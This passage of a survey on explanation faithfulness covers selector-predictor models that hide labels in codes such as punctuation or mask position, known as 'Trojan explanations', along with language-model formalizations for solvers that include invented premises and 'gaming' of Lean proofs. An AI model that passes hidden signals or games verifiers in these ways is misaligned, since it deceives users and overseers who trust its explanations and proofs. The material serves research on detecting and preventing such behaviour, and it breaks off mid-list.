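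Liu and colleagues make the general argument in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, the 2025 paper that reported the full-stop rationale for a beer review. Joint training looks for the rationale Z that best predicts the label Y, and it estimates the relation between them from pairs that the selector g produced. Those pairs reflect P(Y | Z, g), but earlier researchers treated them as samples from P(Y | Z). In the example above, P(Y | Z, g) is 0.9 for a comma and P(Y | Z) is 0.5. Removing misleading correlations from a dataset therefore does not solve the problem, because the selector can add new ones. The paper's experiments use beer reviews that Lei and colleagues had already filtered to remove such correlations.

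In one experiment, Liu and colleagues removed predictive accuracy from the selector's objective, so that it passed on a random 10 per cent of each beer-aroma review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training reviews, close to that of a predictor trained on the full text. The full-text predictor scored only about 58 per cent on the same fragments, where guessing would score 50. They conclude that the fragments contained little real sentiment and that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns.

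The high accuracy did not carry over to the validation reviews, so this experiment mainly shows that a predictor can overfit to noise. The selector had no incentive to help the predictor, and the two could not have developed a code. The 58 per cent may understate what the fragments contained, because the full-text predictor had not learned to read fragments. Still, a predictor that can fit almost anything gives a new selector poor feedback about which words are useful.

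Accuracy is a poor test of whether a system has degenerated. In *FR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this by planting a code. Before joint training, they taught the selector to include or omit the first token of each review according to the review's label, until it did so correctly about 75 per cent of the time. They then trained the selector and predictor together on reviews of a beer's palate. The standard design classified 87.6 per cent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 90.0 per cent without the planted code, but the overlap between the words it selected and those people had marked fell from 65.5 to 8.8 out of 100.

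### Reading the mask and counting punctuation

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* introduces a broader term, "Trojan explanations", for explanations that carry information in a way the user would not expect. Jacovi and Goldberg describe three forms:

- **A signal in the mask.** The label depends on where the selected words are or how many there are, as in the code of first and last words.
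- **An arbitrary token code.** Particular tokens stand for particular labels, as with the comma and the full stop.
- **A default class.** The selector passes on recognizable evidence for every class but one, and the predictor chooses the remaining class when it finds no such evidence. A news classifier might answer "world news" whenever the rationale contains nothing about sport, business or technology. The words a user sees would then have little to do with the answer.

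A Trojan explanation can accompany a sensible decision. If the selector classifies a review correctly but encodes the label in the punctuation it highlights, the user may distrust a correct answer because the highlighted text looks random.

Jacovi and Goldberg tested for the first form by training a separate classifier to reproduce the system's answers from the mask's zeros and ones, without any of the words. On AGNews, which has four topics, guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The classifier recovered the answer 41.4 per cent of the time for the method of Lei and colleagues, 42.4 per cent for the differentiable mask of Bastings and colleagues, and 35.35 per cent for FRESH, which trains its components separately.

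In their second test, the researchers looked for token codes. They counted the commas, full stops, dashes, other symbols and capital letters in each rationale, measured its length, and trained a classifier to predict the system's answer from these measurements. The baseline was a classifier given the same measurements for the full text. The table gives the results of both tests as percentages. A dash marks a system that the researchers could not train successfully.

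| Test | Dataset | Baseline | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask only | SST | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| Mask only | AGNews | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Mask only | IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Mask only | Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| Mask only | 20News (newsgroup posts) | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Mask only | Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |
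| Counts | AGNews | 41.4 | 46.8 | 47.7 | 43.3 |
| Counts | IMDB | 51.2 | 57.8 | – | 52.5 |
| Counts | 20News | 8.9 | – | 9.7 | 12.5 |
| Counts | Elec | 56.4 | 60.4 | – | 57.7 |

The mask predicted the answer better than guessing in every case, although the margin was only 0.1 points for the method of Lei and colleagues on Evidence Inference. Counts from the rationale also predicted the answer better than counts from the full text, by 0.8 to 6.6 points.

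Neither test proves that the predictor used these signals. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the mask test shows only that nothing prevents a predictor from using the mask. A mask might also predict the answer for innocent reasons. It has one entry for each word, so it reveals the length of the text, and length may vary with topic. If reviewers who disliked a film tended to save their verdict for the last sentence, an honest selector would produce different masks for positive and negative reviews. To separate these explanations, a researcher could run the same test on random masks of the same density, which would reveal only the length, and on human-made masks.

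The test with counts has a better baseline, because it measures how well punctuation and capital letters predict the answer without any selection. On AGNews, counts from the full text alone already recover the answer 41.4 per cent of the time. But selection could raise this figure without any hidden signal. A passage about a company merger is likely to contain many capital letters, so a selector that finds the most relevant passage will sharpen the contrast with other topics.

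FRESH scored lower than the jointly trained methods on AGNews and the reviews, as one would expect if joint training encourages codes, but it scored higher on Evidence Inference and 20News. It was above the baseline throughout. Separate training stops the predictor from influencing the selector, but it does not remove label information from the mask. FRESH's support model was trained on the labels, so its importance scores may follow a different pattern for each class, which the predictor can then learn from the rationales.

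A score at the baseline would not rule out a hidden signal either, since neither test would detect a code made of colour words. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that there is no limit to the codes a system might use, and that whether something counts as a Trojan depends on what the user expects, so no fixed list of checks can cover every case.

### Withholding evidence that the answer needs

Another test does not require guessing the code. In a master's thesis, *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, Holvoet (2025) used FEVER's claim-checking task and trained a selector to withhold the claim, which the predictor needed. The Wikipedia article alone is almost useless for this task. A BERT model trained without the claims was right only 53 per cent of the time on validation data, where guessing would score about 50.

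Holvoet added a penalty for every word of the claim that the selector included. The selector then included none of the claim, but the best system still gave the right answer 82 per cent of the time. A BERT model trained on full texts, and not with this selector, read the same rationales and was right 49 per cent of the time. For one claim about the Indonesian province of Papua, the rationale consisted almost entirely of the words "papua", "indonesia" and "guinea", several repeated, yet the predictor correctly answered that the article supported the claim.

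The predictor never received the claim, so the selector must have compared the claim with the article and conveyed the result through its choice of words. Holvoet could not work out how. Reading the rationales revealed no pattern, and an attempt to estimate each word's contribution required too much computation to give reliable results.

The penalty forced the selector into this behaviour, but something similar happened without it. Holvoet trained the ordinary system from seven random starting points at each of two rationale lengths. Across these runs, the selector passed on between 2 and 94 per cent of the claim. Some systems that passed on only 2 to 4 per cent still scored 85 or 86 per cent on the validation data and 75 to 77 per cent on the test data. Systems with the same design and training data can therefore differ greatly in whether their rationales mean anything, so a builder has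 to check each one.

Holvoet subtracts the outside model's accuracy from the predictor's accuracy on the same rationales and calls the gap the degree of unfaithfulness. The gap is 33 points (82 − 49) for the best penalized system, and 3 and 7 points for the best ordinary systems. These systems are still faithful in the sense used here, because the predictor's answer came from the rationale alone. The gap shows how much of a system's accuracy depends on conventions that the selector and predictor share but the outside model does not.

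A model trained on complete texts may do badly on fragments even when they contain real evidence, which could explain part of the gap without a hidden signal. This cannot explain how the penalized system reached 82 per cent without the claim, but it makes smaller gaps hard to interpret. The effect was also much weaker on MultiRC, where Holvoet withheld the question and the proposed answer. The penalized systems scored 58 and 60 per cent there, and the outside model scored 55 and 52 per cent on their rationales. All these experiments used one select-then-predict design, with BERT as both selector and predictor.

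### Adding a third player

Researchers have also tried to prevent degeneration during training. The method in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* starts from the observation that a selector which passes on a comma leaves all the real evidence behind. It adds a second predictor, the complement predictor, which tries to work out the label from the unselected words. The researchers call this a three-player game, because the selector now has to help one predictor and hinder the other. If L_p is the loss of the ordinary predictor and L_c the loss of the complement predictor, the selector incurs the extra penalty

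max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

where h is the margin by which the complement predictor should do worse. Suppose h is 0.5 and the ordinary predictor's loss is 0.3. If the selector passes on only a comma, the complement predictor might have a loss of 0.2, which gives a penalty of 0.6. If the selector passes on the real evidence and the complement predictor's loss rises to 0.9, the penalty is zero.

The researchers also tried a selector that first classifies the full text and then uses the predicted label when it chooses words. This should improve accuracy, but it also makes a code easier to learn. The table shows results on appearance reviews, with rationales of about eight words. For methods without a third player, the researchers trained a separate classifier on the unselected words afterwards.

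| Method | Accuracy from the rationale | Accuracy from the unselected words |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 87.1 | 51.3 |
| Random selection | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Lei and colleagues | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Lei and colleagues, with third player | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Selector that uses the predicted label | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Selector that uses the predicted label, with third player | 85.3 | 73.6 |

With the selector that used the predicted label, accuracy from the rationale nearly matched accuracy from the full text. But the words this selector left out were almost as informative as the whole review, and more informative than those left out by random selection. A selector that passes on so little evidence and still achieves such high accuracy is very probably signaling the label through a code. Adding the third player lowered accuracy from the unselected words by 12 points and accuracy from the rationale by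 less than 2 points.

Even with the third player, the right label could be predicted from the unselected words about 73 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing. This may be because eight words are too few to hold all the evidence in a review that repeats its opinion. Two human evaluators read the reviews with the selected words hidden and said whether they could still judge the sentiment. They found too little evidence in 54.0 per cent of the reviews when the three-player method had chosen the words, compared with 43.5 per cent for the method of Lei and colleagues.

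The researchers prove that a rationale is an optimal solution to their training problem if it is sufficient, compact and leaves too little evidence outside it to predict the label. The proof assumes sufficiently powerful predictors, and it does not show that training will find such a solution. It also does not establish how the predictor uses the rationale. A selector could include all the important phrases, plus a comma only for positive reviews. The complement predictor would then do badly, as intended, but the ordinary predictor could ignore the phrases and use the comma to predict the label.

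### Selecting evidence for each class

Chang and colleagues discourage codes by having selectors look for evidence for a particular label in reviews of both classes. For the label "positive", one selector picks supporting words from positive reviews and another picks them from negative reviews. A discriminator then tries to tell which kind of review each selection came from. The first selector tries to help the discriminator, and the second tries to fool it.

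If the first selector passes on a comma, the second can do the same, since negative reviews contain commas too. The discriminator cannot tell the two apart, so the comma is useless to the first selector. Now suppose the word "superb" appears in 40 per cent of positive reviews and 5 per cent of negative ones. The first selector can pass it on far more often than the second can. The first selector therefore does best by choosing a word that is much more common in positive reviews, which a reader would also regard as evidence.

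Chang and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which a text is an unordered collection of words, and each word occurs independently of the others once the class is known. The proof does not cover a code based on position, because these texts have no word order. In the experiments, the method's rationales overlapped more with human rationales than those from Lei and colleagues' design did on beer appearance (59.9 against 56.2) and palate (50.9 against 47.5), but much less on aroma (40.1 against 57.3). The researchers suggest that the marked passages about aroma often mix praise and criticism, whereas their method looks for only one at a time. The method also takes a candidate label as input, so a builder who wants an answer needs a further step to choose between the labels.

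### Changing what the predictor learns

Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute degeneration partly to the predictor learning faster than the selector. In their tests, the standard design usually found better rationales when the predictor had a lower learning rate than the selector, with the best results at about a fifth of the selector's rate. Instead of tuning these rates, *FR* shares one encoder, the part of the network that turns words into representations, between the two components. The encoder receives the full text for selection and only the rationale for prediction. The design is still faithful by construction, provided that nothing from the first pass reaches the second. Because the encoder also learns from full texts, it is less likely to adapt to meaningless fragments.

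In the experiment with the planted code, the shared encoder had an overlap of 51.0 with human rationales, compared with 8.8 for the standard design, although its accuracy was slightly lower (84.8 against 87.6 per cent). On ordinary beer reviews, the shared encoder raised the overlap for appearance from 72.3 to 82.8. Liu, Wang and colleagues also prove that, if the model has learned the data perfectly, their predictor gives the same answer to every uninformative rationale, which would make codes impossible.

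Most work on these remedies relies on overlap with human rationales, which measures plausibility. High overlap makes it unlikely that the selector is sending a hidden signal through commas and full stops, but the selector could still send one through its choice among several sensible phrases.

The 2025 method by Liu and colleagues adds an attacker, a second selector that looks for words that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pass on a full stop from a negative review, but if the predictor relies on real praise, the attacker will have difficulty finding any in a thoroughly negative review. The attacker's success rate therefore also tests whether the predictor relies on meaningless patterns. The attacker succeeded very often against the standard design, which suggests that the predictor had learned some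 of these patterns, although some successes may have come from reviews containing both praise and criticism.

To discourage such patterns, the researchers train the predictor to give each label equal probability whenever it receives words from the attacker. This could also weaken real evidence, since a negative review may contain some praise. They calculate that if a phrase appears in a share P₁ of positive reviews and a smaller or equal share P₂ of negative ones, the predictor's confidence that the phrase means "positive" will settle at

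1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

This assumes that the selector and the attacker pass on the phrase whenever they can. A phrase in 90 per cent of positive reviews and 10 per cent of negative ones would give a confidence of 0.95, so the predictor can still rely on real evidence. A comma appears in every review, so P₁ = P₂ = 1 and the confidence is 0.75, which is enough for the predictor to answer "positive". The penalty therefore makes a punctuation code less rewarding than evidence specific to one class, but does not rule it out.

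In practice, the attacker's success rate fell to about 50 per cent. Overlap with human rationales improved in all nine combinations of beer aspect and rationale length, by up to 9 points (from 48.8 to 57.8 for appearance). With BERT, adding the method to the shared encoder raised the overlap for appearance from 26.4 to 33.6, but most of the selected words still did not match those people had marked. Liu and colleagues used a single random starting point for all their text experiments, arguing that improvement across so many settings could not be due to chance. Holvoet's results are a reason for caution, since the accuracy of one design at one rationale length ranged from 78 to 87 per cent depending on the starting point.

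Holvoet proposes training the predictor to agree with the outside model. The extra loss is the squared difference between the two models' output scores for the same rationale, and the outside model stays fixed. A private code then increases the loss, because the outside model cannot decode it. The average gap in accuracy between the two models fell from 21 to 8 points with 10 per cent of the text selected, and from 11 to 3 points with 20 per cent. This is partly expected, because the training directly encourages the agreement that the gap measures. The selected words are better evidence, because the selectors now passed on between 60 and 98 per cent of the claim, whereas the share had previously been as low as 2 per cent.

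## Translating a question into a program that a solver runs

A private code works only if the predictor learns what the selector's choices stand for, and a Python interpreter used as the second stage does not learn. It evaluates 20 − 8 to 12 whatever the first stage intended, and anyone who knows Python can check the result. But the language model that translates the question can work out the answer itself and write it into the formalization (the code or logic that the solver receives), so the explanation can still mislead.

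### How Faithful Chain-of-Thought works

The design grew out of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a few worked examples lead a language model to write out its reasoning before answering. The model writes both the reasoning and the answer, and nothing forces the answer to follow from the reasoning. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) reproduce a reply to a school maths problem that gives 0 as the final answer, although the reasoning never mentions 0.

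Their method, Faithful Chain-of-Thought, has three steps and requires no training:

1. The prompt gives the model between six and ten example questions, each with a translation.
2. The model reads a new question and splits it into sub-questions in plain language. Under each sub-question it writes code that answers it.
3. A solver runs the code and returns the answer.

Suppose the question is: "Pens cost $2 for 3. Maya buys 12 and pays with $20. How much change does she get?" A translation in the style of the paper's prompts would look like this:

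```python
# 1. How many packs does Maya buy? (independent, support: ["$2 for 3", "buys 12"])
packs = 12 // 3
# 2. How much does she spend? (depends on 1, support: ["$2 for 3"])
spent = packs * 2
# 3. How much change does she get? (depends on 2, support: ["pays with $20"])
answer = 20 - spent
print(answer)
```

The program computes 4 packs, $8 spent and $12 change. Each comment line, marked with #, contains a sub-question, the earlier sub-questions it depends on, and the support for it, which can be words from the question or outside knowledge, such as the number of days in a week.

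### Code and comments

Python skips comments when it runs a program. If someone rewrote the first comment to have Maya buy five packs, the program would still print 12, but changing "packs * 2" to "packs * 3" would make it print 8. In the notation e = f(x), y = g(e), the explanation e therefore consists only of the lines that the solver executes, and the guarantee covers only those lines. Lyu and colleagues call the whole chain, comments included, a faithful explanation, but the construction doesn't guarantee that the comments are faithful.

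Comments and code can disagree, and the researchers did not require them to match in their main experiments. In a separate test on five sets of maths problems, they imposed three rules: the sub-questions must not depend on each other in a circle, the code must not use a variable its comment leaves out, and the code must use every variable its comment lists. They estimate that between 1.0 and 8.9 per cent of the original programs broke at least one rule. Enforcing all three lowered accuracy on every dataset, by up to 5.9 points, so some programs had reached the right answer even though their comments misdescribed them.

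Comments can still affect the answer indirectly, because the model writes each one before the code beneath it. Removing all comments from the example translations hardly changed accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (72.3 per cent with comments, 72.8 without). On CLUTRR, where the system infers how two people in a short story are related, accuracy fell from 58.9 to 9.3 per cent. The model had to write CLUTRR answers in a notation the researchers had invented, and apparently needed the plain-language steps to do so.

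Variable names work in the same way. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) tested programs on GSM8K with meaningful names such as "money_spent" and with single letters. The interpreter treats both alike, but the model solved 71.8 per cent of the problems with meaningful names and 59.0 per cent with letters. Adding comments to the version with letters raised the figure to 69.0 per cent.

### Three programs that print 12

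The pen question has other translations that give the right answer. In this one, the model has done the arithmetic itself:

```python
# Maya buys 4 packs for $8, so her change is $20 - $8
answer = 12
print(answer)
```

In this one, it has misread the question and reports the number of pens:

```python
# How many pens does Maya buy?
pens = 12
answer = pens
print(answer)
```

The solver's guarantee holds for all three programs, because each time the interpreter produced 12 from the executed lines alone. But only the first program performs the calculation that the question asks for. The second describes it in a comment, which the interpreter ignores. The language model may have done the sum correctly, remembered a similar problem or guessed, and we cannot tell which from the program. As with a selector that passes on a comma, the first stage has already decided the answer.

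The third program is right by coincidence. If Maya had paid with $30, the correct answer would be $22, but a program that counts pens would still print 12. The explanation helps here because a reader who sees the variable "pens" can spot the mistake. A benchmark that compares only final answers would mark all three programs correct. The next section covers ways to catch the faulty ones.

Lyu and colleagues measured how often a right answer came from a bad translation. For each kind of task, they asked people with programming experience to check 100 chains that had led to the right answer. The reviewers judged 92 per cent of the chains for maths problems completely correct, but only 66.7 per cent of those for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. A wrong program often gets a yes-or-no question right by luck. For example, when asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander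 the Great's success, the system correctly answered yes, but its reasoning included the claim that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India.

Wrong answers nearly always come from errors in the translation. The researchers examined 100 wrong answers on GSM8K and found that five came from errors in the dataset's own answers. The other 95 came from what the model wrote, most often a wrong sub-question (49 cases) or code that did not answer its sub-question (24 cases). In one problem, Martin loses 1.25 pounds a week if he eats one breakfast and gains 1.75 if he eats another, and the question is how far apart his weight would be after five weeks. The interpreter correctly ran the model's program, but the program subtracted one total from the other and returned 2.5 pounds instead of adding them to get 6.25 + 8.75 = 15.

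### Choosing a formal language

The formal language determines what the model can express and what the solver can work out from it. Faithful Chain-of-Thought uses different languages for different tasks, and *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) does the same for logic problems. The table lists the languages used in both papers.

| Language | What the model writes | Solver | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
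| Python | Calculations in order | Python interpreter | Arithmetic, dates |
| Datalog and other logic programming | Facts and if-then rules | Datalog interpreter or Pyke | Deduction from known facts |
| PDDL, a planning language | A goal | Planner | Sequences of actions |
| First-order logic | Statements with "all", "some", "not" and "if" | Prover9 | Whether a conclusion follows from premises |
| Constraints over a few values | Variables, their possible values, restrictions | python-constraint | Putting objects in order |
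| Satisfiability formulas | Logical and numerical conditions | Z3 | Scheduling puzzles, systems of equations |

Datalog suits a question such as "Would a pear sink in water?" The model writes that a pear has a density of 0.6 and water a density of 1, and adds the rule that the answer is yes only if the first number is larger. The interpreter only compares the two numbers and answers no. Both densities came from the model's memory, and the faithfulness guarantee does not cover their accuracy.

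With PDDL, the model writes a goal and the solver, a planner, works out the steps. If a user asks a kitchen robot for a snack that is not sweet, the model writes the goal that some snack is with the user and is not sweet. The planner then generates the actions that achieve this, such as finding the snack, picking it up and bringing it over.

First-order logic is useful when the reasoning does not run forwards from the facts. Pan and colleagues give an example about a viewer named Karen. She binge-watches every popular Netflix show, she downloads a Netflix show if and only if she binge-watches it, and she has not downloaded "Black Mirror", which is a Netflix show. Is "Black Mirror" popular? The model writes the first rule as

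∀x (NetflixShow(x) ∧ Popular(x) → BingeWatch(karen, x))

which reads "for every x, if x is a Netflix show and x is popular, then Karen binge-watches x". The prover then has to reason backwards: she did not download the show, so she did not binge-watch it, so it is not popular. Constraints suit puzzles that require someone to eliminate possibilities, for instance five books on a shelf with the blue one to the right of the yellow one. The model gives each book a position from 1 to 5 and writes blue_book > yellow_book.

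An expressive language is useful only if the model can write it. Gao and colleagues preferred Python to specialized languages because models see a lot of it in training. In Pan and colleagues' tests, nearly all of the formalizations that GPT-4 wrote for artificially generated logic problems ran, compared with 79.9 per cent for problems that experts had written in natural English and 32.6 per cent for logic questions from the American law school admission test (AR-LSAT).

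When a formalization fails to run, Logic-LM falls back on ordinary chain-of-thought, which improves its score but gives up the guarantee of faithfulness for that question. On the law school questions, GPT-4 with Logic-LM was right 43.0 per cent of the time overall and 60.0 per cent of the time when its formalization ran. This implies that it was right on about 35 per cent of the rest, the same as chain-of-thought alone. Two-thirds of the answers came from the fallback and so had no guarantee of a faithful explanation. Users could tell which answers these were only if the system reported each fallback, so a builder who wants faithfulness by construction should have the system decline to answer instead.

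The guarantee can also fail after the solver has finished. For AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, Faithful Chain-of-Thought passes the solver's number back to the language model, which picks the closest option, so the program explains the number but not the choice of option.

### Stating a procedure and stating a problem

In the program-aided models of Gao and colleagues, the language model writes a procedure for answering the question. If Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, the model writes Python that multiplies 5 by 3 and subtracts the result from 23. The model chooses the operations and their order, and the interpreter only carries them out. Faithful Chain-of-Thought, which Lyu and colleagues developed at about the same time, uses the same kind of procedure in most tasks but adds sub-questions so that people who can't read code can follow it. Gao and colleagues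 mainly wanted accuracy, and they left comments out of their maths prompts because the comments did not help.

*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three parts of solving a word problem: parsing the text into a formal description, planning the steps that lead to the answer, and executing them. In ordinary chain-of-thought, the language model does all three. When the model writes a Python program, it parses and plans. In SatLM, the model only parses. It writes down what the question states and which quantity to find, and the solver Z3 plans and executes the solution.

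For the pen question, the model would write these conditions:

```python
pens == 3 * packs
spent == 2 * packs
change == 20 - spent
pens == 12
solve(change)
```

The double equals sign means that two quantities are equal, so the order of the lines does not matter. Z3 finds that the conditions force the target to be 12.

Now suppose the question is how many pens Maya bought if she received $14 in change. To write a Python program, the model has to work out the reversed order of steps itself, subtracting 14 from 20 to get $6 spent, dividing by 2 to get three packs and multiplying by 3 to get nine pens. In the SatLM version, it replaces "pens == 12" with "change == 14" and makes "pens" the variable to solve for instead of "change". The other lines stay the same because pens, packs and money are still related in the same way.

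This difference mattered most on problems whose text does not suggest an order of steps. Ye and colleagues used Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, on a set of GSM8K problems that involve systems of equations. SatLM solved 69.4 per cent, compared with 43.4 per cent for Python programs and 46.5 per cent for chain-of-thought. On the whole of GSM8K, where most questions can be solved in the order they are told, SatLM was slightly behind Python (about 72 against 73 per cent). SatLM can also abstain when the conditions contradict each other or allow several answers, which a Python program cannot do.

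Logic-LM also has the language model state the problem, but it chooses among four languages, whereas SatLM translates everything into conditions for Z3. LINC, another system from 2023, uses only first-order logic. Its language model translates each premise and the conclusion, and a theorem prover decides whether the conclusion follows. The boundary between these systems and Faithful Chain-of-Thought is not strict. Ye and colleagues observe that its CLUTRR solver only executes steps that the model has laid out, but in its planning tasks the model already states a goal and the planner finds the steps.

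Unlike a Python program, which shows every step from the question to the answer, a list of conditions shows everything the solver received but not how it reached the answer. Z3 and similar solvers can produce a formal proof, but it is much harder to read than the seven lines about Maya. For many users, the conditions are probably more useful than the proof, since a misreading of the question would appear in the conditions and the solver's own steps are reliable.

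### Results from 2023

Lyu and colleagues tested their method on ten benchmarks with code-davinci-002, a version of Codex. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model always chose the most probable next token.

| Benchmark | Task | Chain-of-thought | Faithful Chain-of-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School maths, up to 8 steps | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| SVAMP | School maths | 77.3 | 83.4 |
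| MultiArith | School maths | 96.5 | 98.8 |
| ASDiv | School maths | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice algebra | 42.1 | 47.2 |
| SayCan | Plans for a kitchen robot | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| StrategyQA | General knowledge, yes or no | 72.5 | 63.0 |
| Date Understanding | Working out dates | 59.9 | 81.6 |
| Sports Understanding | Whether a sports claim is plausible | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| CLUTRR | Family relations | 48.5 | 58.9 |

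Faithful Chain-of-Thought did better than chain-of-thought on nine of the ten benchmarks, but some of the margins are tiny. The 2.9-point gap on SayCan is three of its 103 tasks, and the gaps on ASDiv and Sports Understanding are about four or five questions each. The advantage is convincing on GSM8K, SVAMP, Date Understanding and CLUTRR. When the most common of 40 sampled answers was used for each question, the method did better on only eight benchmarks, because chain-of-thought reached 100 per cent on MultiArith.

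The results depended heavily on which model did the translating. The researchers' blog, DebugML, gives figures for two other OpenAI models of the time. With ChatGPT, accuracy fell from 99.1 to 52.3 per cent on Sports Understanding and from 58.9 to 12.1 per cent on CLUTRR. With GPT-4, it rose to 95.0 per cent on GSM8K. The paper reports only 64.9 per cent for GPT-4 on GSM8K with chain-of-thought, but it also lists 92.0 per cent as the best earlier result, taken from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, so the solver's real advantage was probably closer to 3 points than to 30. These models are now several generations old, and a later section covers more recent ones.

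### Why it lost on StrategyQA

StrategyQA contains questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Lyu and colleagues' method scored 63.0 per cent on it, below chain-of-thought (72.5) and slightly below a prompt that asked for the answer without reasoning (63.9). They examined 70 questions that chain-of-thought got right and their method got wrong. In 29 per cent of these, the model wrote invalid Datalog. In another 24 per cent, it produced an endless list of sub-questions. When the question was whether potatoes are native to Europe, its sub-questions moved from the Andes to South America, the Solar System and the Multiverse, and had not stopped after 40. Irrelevant sub-questions accounted for 17 per cent of the errors, wrong facts for 10 per cent, and faulty reasoning from the right facts for another 10 per cent.

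The researchers mainly blame Codex's lack of practice with Datalog, which is rare in training data. They also suggest that the hard part of many StrategyQA questions is recalling facts, which a solver can't help with. The later results favour this second explanation. GPT-4 is a much stronger model than Codex, yet it scored only 54.0 per cent with the same method, little better than chance. GPT-4 may also have seen too little Datalog, but even with perfect syntax, the solver would have little to do. Once the model has recalled when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented, only one comparison remains.

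### How much the solver contributed

Lyu and colleagues tested the solver's contribution by having the language model write the program and then predict its result itself. Accuracy fell from 72.3 to 21.5 per cent on GSM8K, from 81.6 to 57.9 on Date Understanding and from 58.9 to 40.9 on CLUTRR. On SayCan it rose slightly, from 89.3 to 90.3, because the robot's actions there correspond closely to the steps in the model's translation and the planner contributed little. Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on GSM8K, and accuracy fell from 72.0 to 23.2 per cent, close to the 19.7 per cent for a prompt without reasoning.

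These drops overstate the solver's value because, without a solver, the model had to give the result immediately after the code, without working through it. Chain-of-thought, which lets the model work through the problem, scored 63.3 per cent on GSM8K. In a fairer test, Ye and colleagues had the model write the conditions as usual, then compared three ways of getting the answer from them.

| Method | Systems of equations | GSM8K | CLUTRR |
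|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought, no conditions | 46.5 | 62.7 | 40.8 |
| Conditions, then an immediate answer | 26.6 | 23.7 | 40.7 |
| Conditions, then reasoning in words | 54.5 | 63.2 | 48.9 |
| Conditions, then Z3 | 69.4 | 71.7 | 68.3 |

The solver added 8.5 points on GSM8K, about 15 on systems of equations and about 19 on CLUTRR, compared with a model that reasoned in words from the same conditions. Writing the conditions down helped even without a solver, by about 8 points on systems of equations and on CLUTRR. For each benchmark, the researchers examined 40 questions that Z3 got right and the model's reasoning in words got wrong. On systems of equations, 72.5 per cent of these errors were in planning, such as combining the equations wrongly. On GSM8K as a whole, 57.5 per cent were calculation errors.

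Running a program improves calculation most clearly when the numbers are large. Gao and colleagues made a harder version of GSM8K by replacing one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. Chain-of-thought accuracy fell from 65.6 to 23.1 per cent, while the accuracy of their Python programs fell only from 72.0 to 61.2. They compared the written reasoning for 25 questions in both versions, and in 16 of them it was nearly identical. The model mostly understood the harder questions as well as the originals but failed at the arithmetic.

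## Checking what the solver was given and what the user is told

A solver guarantees that its verdict follows from the formal statement it received. A language model translates the user's question into that statement, and in many systems a language model also turns the verdict into the sentence the user reads. The solver's guarantee covers neither step, so the answer can be wrong or misleading even if the solver makes no mistakes.

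### How a valid proof can rest on a bad translation

Suppose a user says that Rex is a dog and that every trained dog is calm, then asks whether Rex is calm. The right answer is that we cannot tell, because the user hasn't said whether Rex is trained. The table shows a correct formalization and five faulty ones.

| Formalization | Error | Is Rex calm? |
|---|---|---|
| Dog(rex) and ∀x (Dog(x) ∧ Trained(x) → Calm(x)) | None | Cannot tell |
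| Dog(rex) and ∀x (Dog(x) ∧ Trained(x) ∧ Calm(x)) | Mistranslation ("and" in place of "if") | Yes |
| Dog(rex) and ∀x (Dog(x) → Calm(x)) | Dropped condition | Yes |
| Correct version plus Trained(rex) | Invented premise | Yes |
| Correct version plus Calm(rex) | Conclusion written in as a premise | Yes |
| Correct version plus ¬Dog(rex) | Contradiction | Both yes and no |

The solver makes no mistake in any row. In the last row, the formalization contains a contradiction, so the solver can prove any statement. This error is the easiest to catch, because a system can try to prove both the conclusion and its negation and reject the formalization if both attempts succeed. Dropping a whole premise usually reduces what the solver can prove, so it may return "cannot tell" when the right answer is yes.

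Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, use a classification much like this one. They call an error "gaming" if it lets a proof succeed where a faithful formalization would have failed. The definition depends only on the outcome, not on the model's intent.

Some sentences have no single correct formalization. "Every student read a book" may mean that all the students read the same book or that each read a possibly different one. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) lists this kind of ambiguity as one of two main difficulties. The other is that models misuse the formal language, read too much into a sentence, leave out part of what it says or cover only the common cases.

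Faulty formalizations often run without an error message. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), 96.1 per cent of translations into the planning language PDDL were syntactically correct, but only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent had the right meaning. A faulty formalization can even give the right verdict, which Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) call "verdict-preserving unfaithfulness" in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*. If a rule says that a parcel must weigh more than 5 kilograms and the model writes "less than 5", a solver checking whether any parcel can meet the rule will return yes either way. Similarly, the program that counted Maya's pens printed 12, which was also her change.

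### Gaming in one pass and in two stages

Kim and colleagues tested whether strong models exploit this gap. They gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, 203 from the FOLIO dataset and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each problem has several premises and a conclusion, and the model has to say whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain. The models wrote their formalizations and proofs in Lean, a language for stating and proving theorems. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid, but it accepts any premise that the code declares. When the checker rejected the code, the model received the error message and could try again, with up to three attempts.

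In the one-pass design, the model wrote the premises, the theorem and the proof together, under one of three prompts:

- **Baseline.** The model chose which answer to prove.
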